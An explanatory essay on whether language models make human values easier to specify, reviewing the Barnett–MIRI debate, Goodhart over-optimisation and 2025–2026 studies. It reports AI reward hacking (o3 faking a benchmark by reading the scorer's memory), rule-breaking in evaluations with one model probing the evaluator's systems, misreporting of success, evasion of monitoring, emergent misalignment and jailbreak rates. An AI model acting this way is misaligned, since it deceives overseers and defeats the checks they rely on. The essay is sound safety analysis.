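Barnett had written that people could connect a value function directly to an AI. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the function has to exist physically somewhere, so the AI might tamper with it. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works just as well for getting it pressed. A software judge also runs on a physical computer, which a capable enough agent might be able to change.

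Barnett was more optimistic that people could stay in control of the judge. He argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, and that developers can use simpler AI tools, with no goals of their own, to help check what a more capable system does. This argument is reasonable for systems whose work people can check with that help. But the goals in the table still differ, because an agent that can't fool its judge today might do so if it became able to. An explicit function makes the target easier to state, but developers still need a way to tell which of these goals their agent has learned.

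### What model judges have achieved

Developers already use language models to evaluate other models' answers. They can write a set of principles, show a model two answers to the same question and ask which one follows the principles better. The model's choices then replace human rankings in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method like this in 2022 called constitutional AI. It comes close to Barnett's idea, because a few pages of ordinary English can guide training as long as the model applying them can already interpret the words correctly.

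Automatic scoring also lets AI systems search for better training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains models to avoid problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agent needed very little human help and did better than methods that didn't adapt to their results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this idea on ten known problems, including deception, invented facts and leaks of private information. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on three to five tests. Some tests used fixed rules to grade the answers,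 and others used a language model.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raises a model from 60% to 90% gains 30 of the 40 possible points, so it scores 75%. The researchers combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that scores 90% on one test and 10% on another gets 30% overall instead of 50%.

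The agents improved the scores on all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. For each problem, their top method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never saw, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is uneven because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

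These results give Barnett a better reply to the phone call example. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,601 methods, far more than human raters could have scored in the same time. About 74% of the methods used the small model's own answers as training material, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. On sycophancy, nearly every method trained the model on its own answers in which it hadn't given way to the user. The models could evidently already produce better answers, and training made them do so more often. Training of this kind uses what a model knows to change how it behaves.

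In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of around 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands of comparisons or more, although they cover much more than these ten problems.

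The study gives less support to the idea of one general function for what is good. People chose the ten problems and the tests for each, and improvements from training on a single test didn't carry over to others. The tests measure behaviour, so they can't show which of Kokotajlo's three goals a model has learned. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks. They also had to exclude the 2.4% of attempts in which the agents cheated.

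Any judge that people build may eventually be weaker than the AI it is supposed to train. In another 2026 project, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those two figures were 60% and 80%, for example, the strong model would have reached 79.4%. The research took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. But the agents could measure their progress only because correct answers existed, and most hard questions about what is good have no answer key.

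Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check, and that AI systems working on them could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers could then believe they had aligned a model when they hadn't, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and limit their own conclusions to problems that people already know how to measure.

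## How exact a specification of human values has to be

If developers could make an AI pursue whatever a judge model rates as good, they would still need to know how good the judge has to be. Barnett asked only that it match an ordinary person's judgment. Soares thought this standard was far too low for something an AI would optimise for, while Bensinger thought the difficulty lay elsewhere.

### What people say and what they would conclude

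One commenter noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values." Barnett's sense covers what people say they value, which you can learn from GPT-4 or a random passer-by. The MIRI sense is closer to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The commenter expected that finding values of that kind would take new concepts and new moral arguments and be about as hard as making scientific discoveries, which was far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also wasn't sure that the MIRI sense was coherent.

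The two senses can lead to opposite results. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a function that matched ordinary opinion would have rated it acceptable. If those people would have rejected slavery after enough honest reflection, a function of the MIRI kind would have rated it wrong from the start.

As evidence of what MIRI meant, the commenter quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that no training data can fully mark out a category such as "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them first. Barnett agreed that the complete problem, as Yudkowsky saw it, called for something like CEV. But he counted GPT-4 as progress towards the task-directed AI that Yudkowsky recommended building first. Yudkowsky had written that aiming for such an AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".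 An ordinary person's judgement could be enough for this limited AI but not for one that runs the world.

### Soares on indirection

Soares thought that good answers to moral dilemmas don't identify anything "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning a goal that still has good results when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can. People who uploaded their minds to computers might eventually build a wonderful civilisation, but Soares thought that very little of what would let them do so shows up in their answers to moral dilemmas.

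He supported this with an argument he remembered hearing from Yudkowsky, though he hadn't looked for the original. In the argument, an AI doesn't know whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It can find out by constructing something that looks good to people but isn't. People approve of it, so the AI concludes that its goal is approval. Even if all their earlier answers were sincere and sensible, those answers would not have ruled this out.

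Barnett replied that either people in general can't single out anything robustly worth optimising for, or only extraordinary people can. He found the view "a little silly" if Soares meant that ordinary people couldn't do this even in groups and after long deliberation. Soares answered that people can't do it directly, in a form that someone could connect to a superintelligence, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by telling the AI to pursue whatever human reflection would arrive at.

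Soares said that value learning isn't all that hard if you can assume that indirection works, but he expected some details to be difficult, including whose reflection the AI should follow. "Whatever careful people would conclude" and "whatever GPT's model of a person would conclude" sound alike, and might give the same answer to every dilemma anyone has thought of. Soares expected an AI that followed the model to do significantly worse, because small flaws in the model's picture of how people reflect would compound. To use invented numbers, if reflection takes 300 steps and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error that no later step corrects, the chance of avoiding every such error is only about 5%.

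That calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an argument that they should shrink over time, because an AI that wants to do what people want has a reason to learn more precisely what that is. On this view, the AI's first guess only has to be good enough that the AI doesn't kill everyone while it is still learning, and that it understands that people want it to be honest and willing to shut down.

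GPT-4's ordinary judgement looks like a reasonable first guess at human values, which would make it more useful than Soares allows. But the argument works only for an AI that treats the guess as provisional and aims to correct it, because an AI that just maximises the first guess has no reason to improve it.

### A good person with unlimited power

Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike, with their moral faculties intact, would destroy the world. If they wouldn't, an AI with the same morals shouldn't either. Vaniver answered "probably yes", and thought that some level of morality and intelligence would be enough but wasn't confident what that level was. Such a person would have to leave others free while preventing them from causing catastrophes, and could get that balance wrong in many ways. People have also done very little practical thinking about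 how to be a good god-emperor, so the person's moral faculties would probably need to develop a lot.

Barnett had also pointed out that Yudkowsky preferred enhanced humans to an AI built from scratch. Vaniver understood Yudkowsky to see enhancement as the least bad option rather than a safe one. Greater intelligence helps with moral judgement. People also have some experience of teaching values to other people, and it will probably carry over better to enhanced humans than to AI systems. This explains Yudkowsky's preference, but it also suggests that ordinary values are a good starting point if whoever has them can improve on them.

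Another commenter suspected the MIRI side of switching standards. Its defenders ask for much more than ordinary judgement when they discuss very powerful AI, but they illustrate the danger with the mother in the burning building, where any adult's judgement would do. Someone replied that a more capable AI could go wrong even there. It might just tell you your mother is fine and simulate a phone call from her to keep you happy. An ordinary person who knew the facts would be horrified. The AI succeeds because the person hearing the call can't see what happened to the mother, so better moral judgement wouldn't help.

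Bensinger denied that the standard of judgement was the crux. He ranked three goals by how much information developers would have to get into an AI. Making it corrigible takes the least, making it behave like a trustworthy human takes much more, and making it carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition takes even more. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for scanning and emulating human brains and then shut itself down. Such an AI might never need to think about anything outside one room, let alone solve problems in moral philosophy.

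Bensinger worried that even corrigibility takes a large number of bits to specify. He also thought that training an AI to be competent and efficient works against making it corrigible, and that nobody can safely provide good examples of some of the behaviour people need. For instance, developers can't give a superintelligence a real opportunity to destroy the world and then correct it if it does.

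If Bensinger is right, Barnett's standard may be high enough for the first powerful AI systems, and the arguments about CEV concern a later stage. Soares would probably accept part of this, since he also advised aiming first for a small but decisive task. Bensinger and Soares would still disagree with Barnett about how much an adequate description of values helps when nobody can reliably install it in an AI.

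### How a harder search finds the errors

A commenter on Barnett's post said that the more optimisation power a system has, the more exactly people need to specify its objective.

A system generates plans at random, a judge scores them, and the system carries out the highest-scoring plan. The plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the judge scores 9,999 in every 10,000 plans exactly right. The remaining plan is worthless, but some feature of it causes the judge to score it 12.

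| Plans searched | Chance that a worthless plan wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | Almost 0 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so anyone watching only the scores would think results were still improving. But the true value peaks at about 100 plans and then collapses. If the judge were fooled by only one plan in a million, the value would still collapse, but the peak would come at about 1,000 plans. Making the judge 100 times more reliable therefore allows only ten times as much searching before results get worse.

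Other kinds of error do less harm. Suppose that true values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is then error and half is true value, however many plans the system searches. The winner's true value keeps growing as the search expands, from about 1.8 standard deviations above average in a search of 100 plans to about 3.4 in a search of a million.

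How often a judge is right matters less than whether it ever makes very large mistakes that a search for plans can reach. Ordinary people agree about most everyday cases, but con artists exploit the exceptions. A system that designs its plans might reach those exceptions much sooner than one that draws plans at random. But some mistakes may be so unusual that a system would rarely come across them unless something was actively looking for ways to fool the judge.

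### Complexity and fragility

The complexity of human values is easy to confuse with their fragility, which is how much a small error in describing them matters. A phone book is complex but still useful with one wrong digit, while a single phone number is simple and fails with the same error. If human values are complex but not fragile, a long and slightly faulty description would be good enough. GPT-4's answers are evidence that a machine can learn something complex, but how accurate the description has to be depends on fragility, which Barnett set aside.

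Yudkowsky argued for fragility with examples, such as an AI that has every human value except the dislike of boredom and so might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a more formal argument. The closest he found was a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Two sets of values may agree about all the options that people normally meet, but disagree in the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The best option by one set of values could then be no better, by the other, than a random arrangement of matter.

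Carlsmith didn't consider this conclusive, since it leaves open when and why the agreement would break down. There is also no agreed way to measure how far apart two sets of values are, so it is unclear what counts as a slight difference.

Carlsmith's main concern was that the argument covers any difference in values, so it seems to apply between people too. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best possible experience. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value if they had complete control. Carlsmith used a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likened moral theories to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend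 a universe full of blissful drugged rats, and religion an eternity of singing hymns.

This generalizes Barnett's question about the godlike good person. Anyone who thinks such a person would do a decent job has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people, and then ask whether the same explanation could hold for an AI. One possible answer is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other. Another is that people currently get along partly because none of them has unlimited power, which would make fragility as much a problem of power as of values.

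### When leaving something out does harm

In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced a mathematical model of what goes wrong when a description of human values leaves some of them out. Neth analyses it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A system maximises a proxy, a measure that omits some features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the system will eventually push every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still going to those features could raise the proxy instead.

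In one of Neth's examples, x is happiness, y is beauty, and the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, and the system optimizes only for happiness.

1. At first there are spare resources. Happiness can rise to 3.58 without any loss of beauty, which brings the total to 6.58, very close to the best possible.
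2. More happiness now has to come at the expense of beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back at 6.
3. The system continues until happiness is about 4.25 and beauty is 0, for a total of 4.25.

Gaining the last quarter point of happiness means losing 2 points of beauty. But if the world had started with 2 points of each, the same final state would have been a small improvement on the original total of 4. Whether maximising a proxy leaves people worse off therefore depends partly on how good things were beforehand.

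Neth proposes a condition under which optimizing for an incomplete specification of human values always ends in harm. Some omitted feature must currently be above its minimum, and letting it fall to the minimum must make the world worse than it is now, however much everything else improves. This is plausible for many things people care about. For example, it is hard to think of a gain in income that would make up for the complete loss of friendship. The result concerns the long run and doesn't predict how soon the harm would begin.

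A language model judge fits this theory imperfectly, because it doesn't leave out friendship or beauty. GPT-4 will object to a world without them if asked about one. Such a judge is more likely to miss facts that are absent from the description it reads, such as what really happened to the mother while the AI was simulating her voice.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the idea of a near miss. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current technology is too poor to get that close. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to get some parts of their goals roughly right in training, but to pursue them outside training in ways that nobody wanted. If he is right, their goals will be so far off that it matters little whether a description of human values as good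 as human judgement would be good enough.

### Using judgement as a filter

In the same essay, Carlsmith accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a nearly worthless future. But he thinks developers should avoid building such an AI and aim for one that follows instructions safely. He argues that a slightly odd concept of a cat may be good enough for recognising pictures of cats, but still produce something bizarre when a system uses it to create the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

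The earlier example with 10,000 plans shows how much this could help. Suppose the system uses the judge only to rule out plans that score below 8, then picks one of the others at random. About 2,000 accurately scored plans pass for every one that fools the judge, so the chance of picking a worthless plan is about 0.05%, compared with 63% when the system takes the top scorer. Searching more plans doesn't raise that chance, but the chosen plan has an average true value of about 9, a little below the best available.

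This is the strongest reason to think Barnett's standard could be enough. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value but no comparable argument for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a slight flaw in how an AI decides whether to obey probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power, even though the AI behaved perfectly in training.

However, the system in the example chooses at random among the plans that pass, and a useful AI would not. People will want some systems to pursue demanding goals over long periods, and such a system has a reason to look for plans that both pass the filter and serve its goal. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, might still find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a real problem, but considers it more manageable while AI systems have few opportunities to take over.

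### What happens to reward models and model judges

In 2022 Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a system optimises against an imperfect reward model. Nobody can measure true human values directly, so experiments of this kind use a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human preferences. Researchers train a smaller proxy on the gold model's verdicts, optimise against the proxy, and check the results with the gold model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the two models' scores grew as optimisation increased, and that fairly simple formulas could predict its growth.

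The pattern Lambert warned about, in which scores rise while answers get worse, occurs when developers train a model on the scores. According to the same survey, it also occurs when they generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the procedure in the table of plans above.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. They also tried adding noise to the preferences. One type of formula fitted the results well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. Damage from over-optimisation therefore seems regular enough to study and plan for, at least when researchers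 have a gold model to measure it with.

Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict do better, but they don't remove the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on the verdicts of small judges with 1.7 billion parameters, then had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. All the trained models eventually earned very high scores from their own judges. Those scores rose fastest for models trained with non-reasoning judges, but gpt-oss-120b's grades for the same models fell to a very low level. Its grades for models trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and then fell less severely.

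These results support Soares on the main point, since judges that give useful verdicts at first can become misleading when a system optimises hard against them. They also support Barnett's hope that better judges will help, because the reasoning judges allowed more real progress before the decline. Neither set of experiments tests a judge as capable as the best current models. The gold standard is also a model, so if a trained system learned to fool both it and the smaller judge, the researchers would mistakenly record an improvement.

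Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold model they can use to judge when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a position paper, argues that it is impossible to know in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The regular curves in the reward model experiments don't refute this, because researchers fitted them using gold scores, which nobody has for human values.

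Neth discusses a less restrictive approach called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let a system optimise it, and stop as soon as things get worse. Then they try to improve the proxy and start again. They need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly. This could work well for public policy, where a government can abandon a target that is doing harm. With a capable AI, it also requires the system to let people switch it off, and it fails if the AI can make a decline look like progress, as the simulated phone call would.

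## Whether language models act on the values they can state

Even a very good description of human values helps only if an AI acts on it. MIRI researchers think GPT-4's sensible answers are little evidence of whether it will, since predicting what people prefer is different from preferring it. Their critics think training already gets models to behave decently most of the time, and that this is some evidence. In 2023 both sides argued mostly from theory. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models do things they themselves describe as wrong.

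### Why knowledge might come free when caring doesn't

A commenter on Barnett's post asked why it should be so much harder to get human values into an AI's preferences than into its beliefs. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about biochemistry and economics too, and it will fail at tasks in all three. But an AI can be just as good at astrophysics whether or not it cares about human welfare. Training for general competence therefore improves an AI's knowledge of people as a side effect, but doesn't make the AI care about them.

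Bensinger used the same point to explain why complexity still matters when AI systems learn complicated things so easily. Developers can give an AI an accurate picture of the world economy without listing all the facts. If it has good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, it will work out the rest. But that reasoning and knowledge won't make it *want* a particular state of the economy, because good reasoning doesn't lead to any particular wish.

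A commenter called 1a3orn replied that this depends entirely on how developers train the AI. 1a3orn argued that if half of the training examples reward the model for doing the right thing, training penalizes bad preferences as much as false beliefs. 1a3orn guessed that Bensinger would respond that the method works on simple systems but fails once an AI solves problems unlike anything in its training, or does work that people can no longer judge.

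Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that developers train to have many abilities and to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. He accepted that training gives it some push towards diamond. But an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi might make diamond just as diligently if it had worked out that its programmers wanted diamond, so training wouldn't favour an AI that wanted diamond over this one. Bensinger added that getting better at some Atari games helps with others but doesn't make an AI care more about diamond. He also argued that having part of a goal doesn't push an AI towards the rest, so an AI that has come to like carbon atoms is under no extra pressure to like them arranged as diamond.

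1a3orn was still unconvinced, particularly by the last point, and argued that training feedback gets finer as a model's mistakes get smaller. A model that has learned never to lie will be penalised for telling the truth to Nazis hunting for fugitives, and will learn the exception. In 1a3orn's view, MIRI talked as if some abstract law pulled AI systems towards competence and away from good values, when in practice developers control every adjustment that training makes. Another commenter, Thoth Hermes, thought bad preferences have bad consequences for an AI outside training too, because people may modify or destroy it if they dislike its goals.

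1a3orn is right that developers can penalize bad preferences, but Bensinger's asymmetry still holds for where the feedback comes from. Tomorrow's weather will test today's forecast even if nobody understands meteorology. But a person has to judge whether advice was honest or merely flattering, and enjoying the flattery may bias that judgment. Developers therefore get accurate feedback on a model's beliefs about almost everything, while feedback on its conduct is only as good as the judgment of the people who give it. The pi-calculating AI is a separate problem, which even perfect feedback on behaviour wouldn't solve.

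### How anyone would know what a model cares about

One commenter challenged Yudkowsky's distinction by asking how anybody knows that GPT-4 only predicts our preferences and doesn't hold them. The commenter often heard people dismiss practical alignment work because it doesn't get the AI to "actually care", and asked what evidence about the inside of a model could support such a claim.

The obvious evidence on this question is that the first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting text. One commenter thought this proved very little, because one can't tell from a training objective what structure a network develops to meet it. The commenter did count researchers' ability to make a model less sycophantic as real evidence of control over its motives. Stephen McAleese saw no clear distinction between predicting and preferring, because a reward model usually starts out as a language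 model.

A commenter called Max H thought a complete emulation of a human brain would have preferences in the way people do, but was sceptical that current models want anything, because they copy a few features of the brain and leave out others that may be essential. When developers run a model repeatedly inside a program that plans and acts, Max H thought any agency belonged more to the whole system than to the model. This doubt is reasonable, but it weakens confident claims on either side. If GPT-4 has no preferences at all, neither its good behaviour nor the absence of sinister behaviour is evidence about whether developers can instil good ones.

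Vojta Kovarik, who thought Barnett had misrepresented the MIRI position, suggested a testable version of it. Kovarik accepted that current models care about our preferences and their guardrails, but said the issue was whether powerful AI systems would care *robustly*. A system that cares robustly would not also care about something else, such as accurate prediction. It would generalise correctly instead of ending up merely seeking approval, and it would keep caring under much greater optimisation pressure, for example when working on its own for a long time.

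Kovarik said it would be persuasive if nobody could talk models out of their rules, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs. Models have become more resistant, but people can still do this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to break 24 models. Their attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. At a 0.3% success rate, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters can also lower the success rate without changing what the model itself is disposed to do.

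### Whether human data makes caring easier

Barnett claimed only that specifying values had become easier. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, thought that the way developers train models also makes it easier to give them good values. He explained this view in a 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky.

Much of this case concerns the comparison with evolution, which failed to make people care about passing on their genes. Pope pointed out that evolution could change only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and couldn't adjust what a particular brain had come to want. Training directly adjusts the weights, which contain anything like values that a network has. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it, whereas a language model already has a concept of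 human values while developers are training it.

Yudkowsky often mentions ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved. Pope argued that people seek it out because their brains rewarded them when they ate it before. His lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He acknowledged that this isn't easy to follow, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

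Pope also argued that developers' ability to instil a behaviour is roughly proportional to the number of examples they have of it. Yudkowsky's test of alignment was to have an AI copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells without destroying the world. Nobody has copied a strawberry this way, so an AI has no examples to imitate. Human writing contains many examples of people treating each other decently, so ordinary decency should be a much easier target than strawberries or diamonds.

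A reply on MIRI's side of the 2023 discussion anticipated this, arguing that human data has few examples of the traits people most need in a powerful AI, such as accepting correction or keeping its side effects small, because they aren't part of everyday human life. Someone objected that people do write about these traits, but writing about a trait is different from having it. The same data also shows people cutting corners, gaming targets and covering their tracks, and Pope's rule about examples applies equally to that behavior.

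Zack Davis turned the disagreement into a dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, in October 2023. The optimistic Simplicia shows the pessimistic Doomimir a conversation in which she tells GPT-4 that she needs to shut it down to change its goals, and it agrees. Doomimir calls this roleplay, arguing that a captured alien forced to act in a play could learn her lines perfectly, but that her character's obedience in the script would not reassure a director who worried she would revolt after the show.

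Simplicia answers that the alien had goals of her own before anyone captured her, whereas a network starts with none and training fits it to data. Her evidence is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Researchers trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible problems, and it also solved the remaining 700 or so. Training found a function that does the arithmetic, even though countless others fit the training problems and go wrong on the rest. Doomimir wants "unity of will", an AI that is on our side throughout and doesn't have to be outwitted. Simplicia thinks the way to get it is to train on enormous amounts of human behaviour.

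She concedes that obedience should break down somewhere between GPT-4 and an extremely powerful AI, and asks where. Doomimir doesn't say, but he thinks it's unwise to run a system that would look for ways to kill you if it had more computing power, hoping it doesn't get that far. Arithmetic is also an easier case than values, because anyone can check the 700 unseen answers.

Two objections in the comments on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* affect how to read later experiments. One commenter saw no evidence of an actress inside GPT-4, or of one growing as models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Another objected that Simplicia had only exchanged sentences about shutdown with a model and had never tried to shut one down. The relevant evidence, in this commenter's view, would be what a system did when someone tried to shut it down. A third commenter proposed a simple test in which a model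 is given a command that it believes will permanently delete it, then told to shut itself down, to see whether it uses the command.

### Cheating that models can recognise

Tests of what models do, as opposed to what they say, became common once companies began selling models that write and run programs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one of the clearest gaps between the two. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, noticed impossibly high scores while testing OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. The model was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

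In one task, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that would have let the software time it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

METR added instructions to another task and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

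These results show that o3 could tell what users wanted, at least when asked. Earlier systems that exploited their scoring did not understand what their designers intended, so their behaviour couldn't show whether such understanding would have changed it. Understanding the user's intention was not enough to make o3 act on it, which is the gap the MIRI authors had been describing. However, o3 gave the ten answers after it had produced the plan, and a model that judges a finished plan correctly may not have made that judgement while producing it.

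The results are weaker evidence about whether o3 has a deeper goal. METR found that o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on its broader set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on the AI research tasks, where o3 could read the scoring code, and on one of them it cheated in every run. METR acknowledged that the model might treat such tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are fair, and that it could probably tell the scientific story was artificial. o3 also described its tricks openly, which a capable schemer wouldn't do.

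Pope's account explains the cheating well. Training rewards whatever scores highly, so if cheating scored highly in training, developers were rewarding it. METR gives much the same explanation and notes that its tasks are more like those developers use to train models for high scores than those they use to train models to behave well. "Don't reward bad actions" is correct advice, but it was hard to follow even where the bad action was visible in the code. Several companies had a commercial reason to stop the cheating and hadn't managed to.

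In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models don't always admit to cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to break the rules. In one test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

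When AISI asked the models about such actions, the models called them wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding of the rules, in which case the models failed partly because they lacked knowledge. If they were misreporting, they were being dishonest, and Barnett's explicit value function depends on honesty. Either way, a model's opinion of its own conduct is unreliable. Yet AISI found most of its cases by having a separate language model read the records, with people checking the results. A model could evidently be useful for judging conduct other than its own, which is closer to what Barnett had in mind.

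Some models recognised the problem before they acted. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. At least in those cases, the doubt raised about o3, that its answers came too late, does not apply.

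Clearer rules help more than METR's experience with o3 suggested. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, since 37.1% of the passes involved it. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the tasks allowed. That uncertainty can't explain the cheating that remained, or why four models cheated more after a warning.

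All of these were tests, and a model might recognise them as such. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for real programming. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a software test it couldn't get to pass, then reported that the tests had been successfully converted. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them anyway without saying so. Most sessions had neither problem, which supports Kovarik's view that current models care to some extent. The failures resemble those of an employee who wants to appear to have finished the work, and they require no plan beyond the task.

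### When a little training changes a lot of behaviour

Researchers have also tested how firmly good conduct is fixed in a model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect in three models, one trained on medical examples, one on financial examples and one on sports examples. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

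According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), these rates can change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and they may fail to distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. The damage also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

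An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closest to separating what a model represents from how it behaves. Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it ran. The pattern represented honesty and was taken from the model before the risky-advice training. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both above the original score. The old pattern still worked, so the training had evidently changed the model's behavior without destroying its internal representation of honesty.

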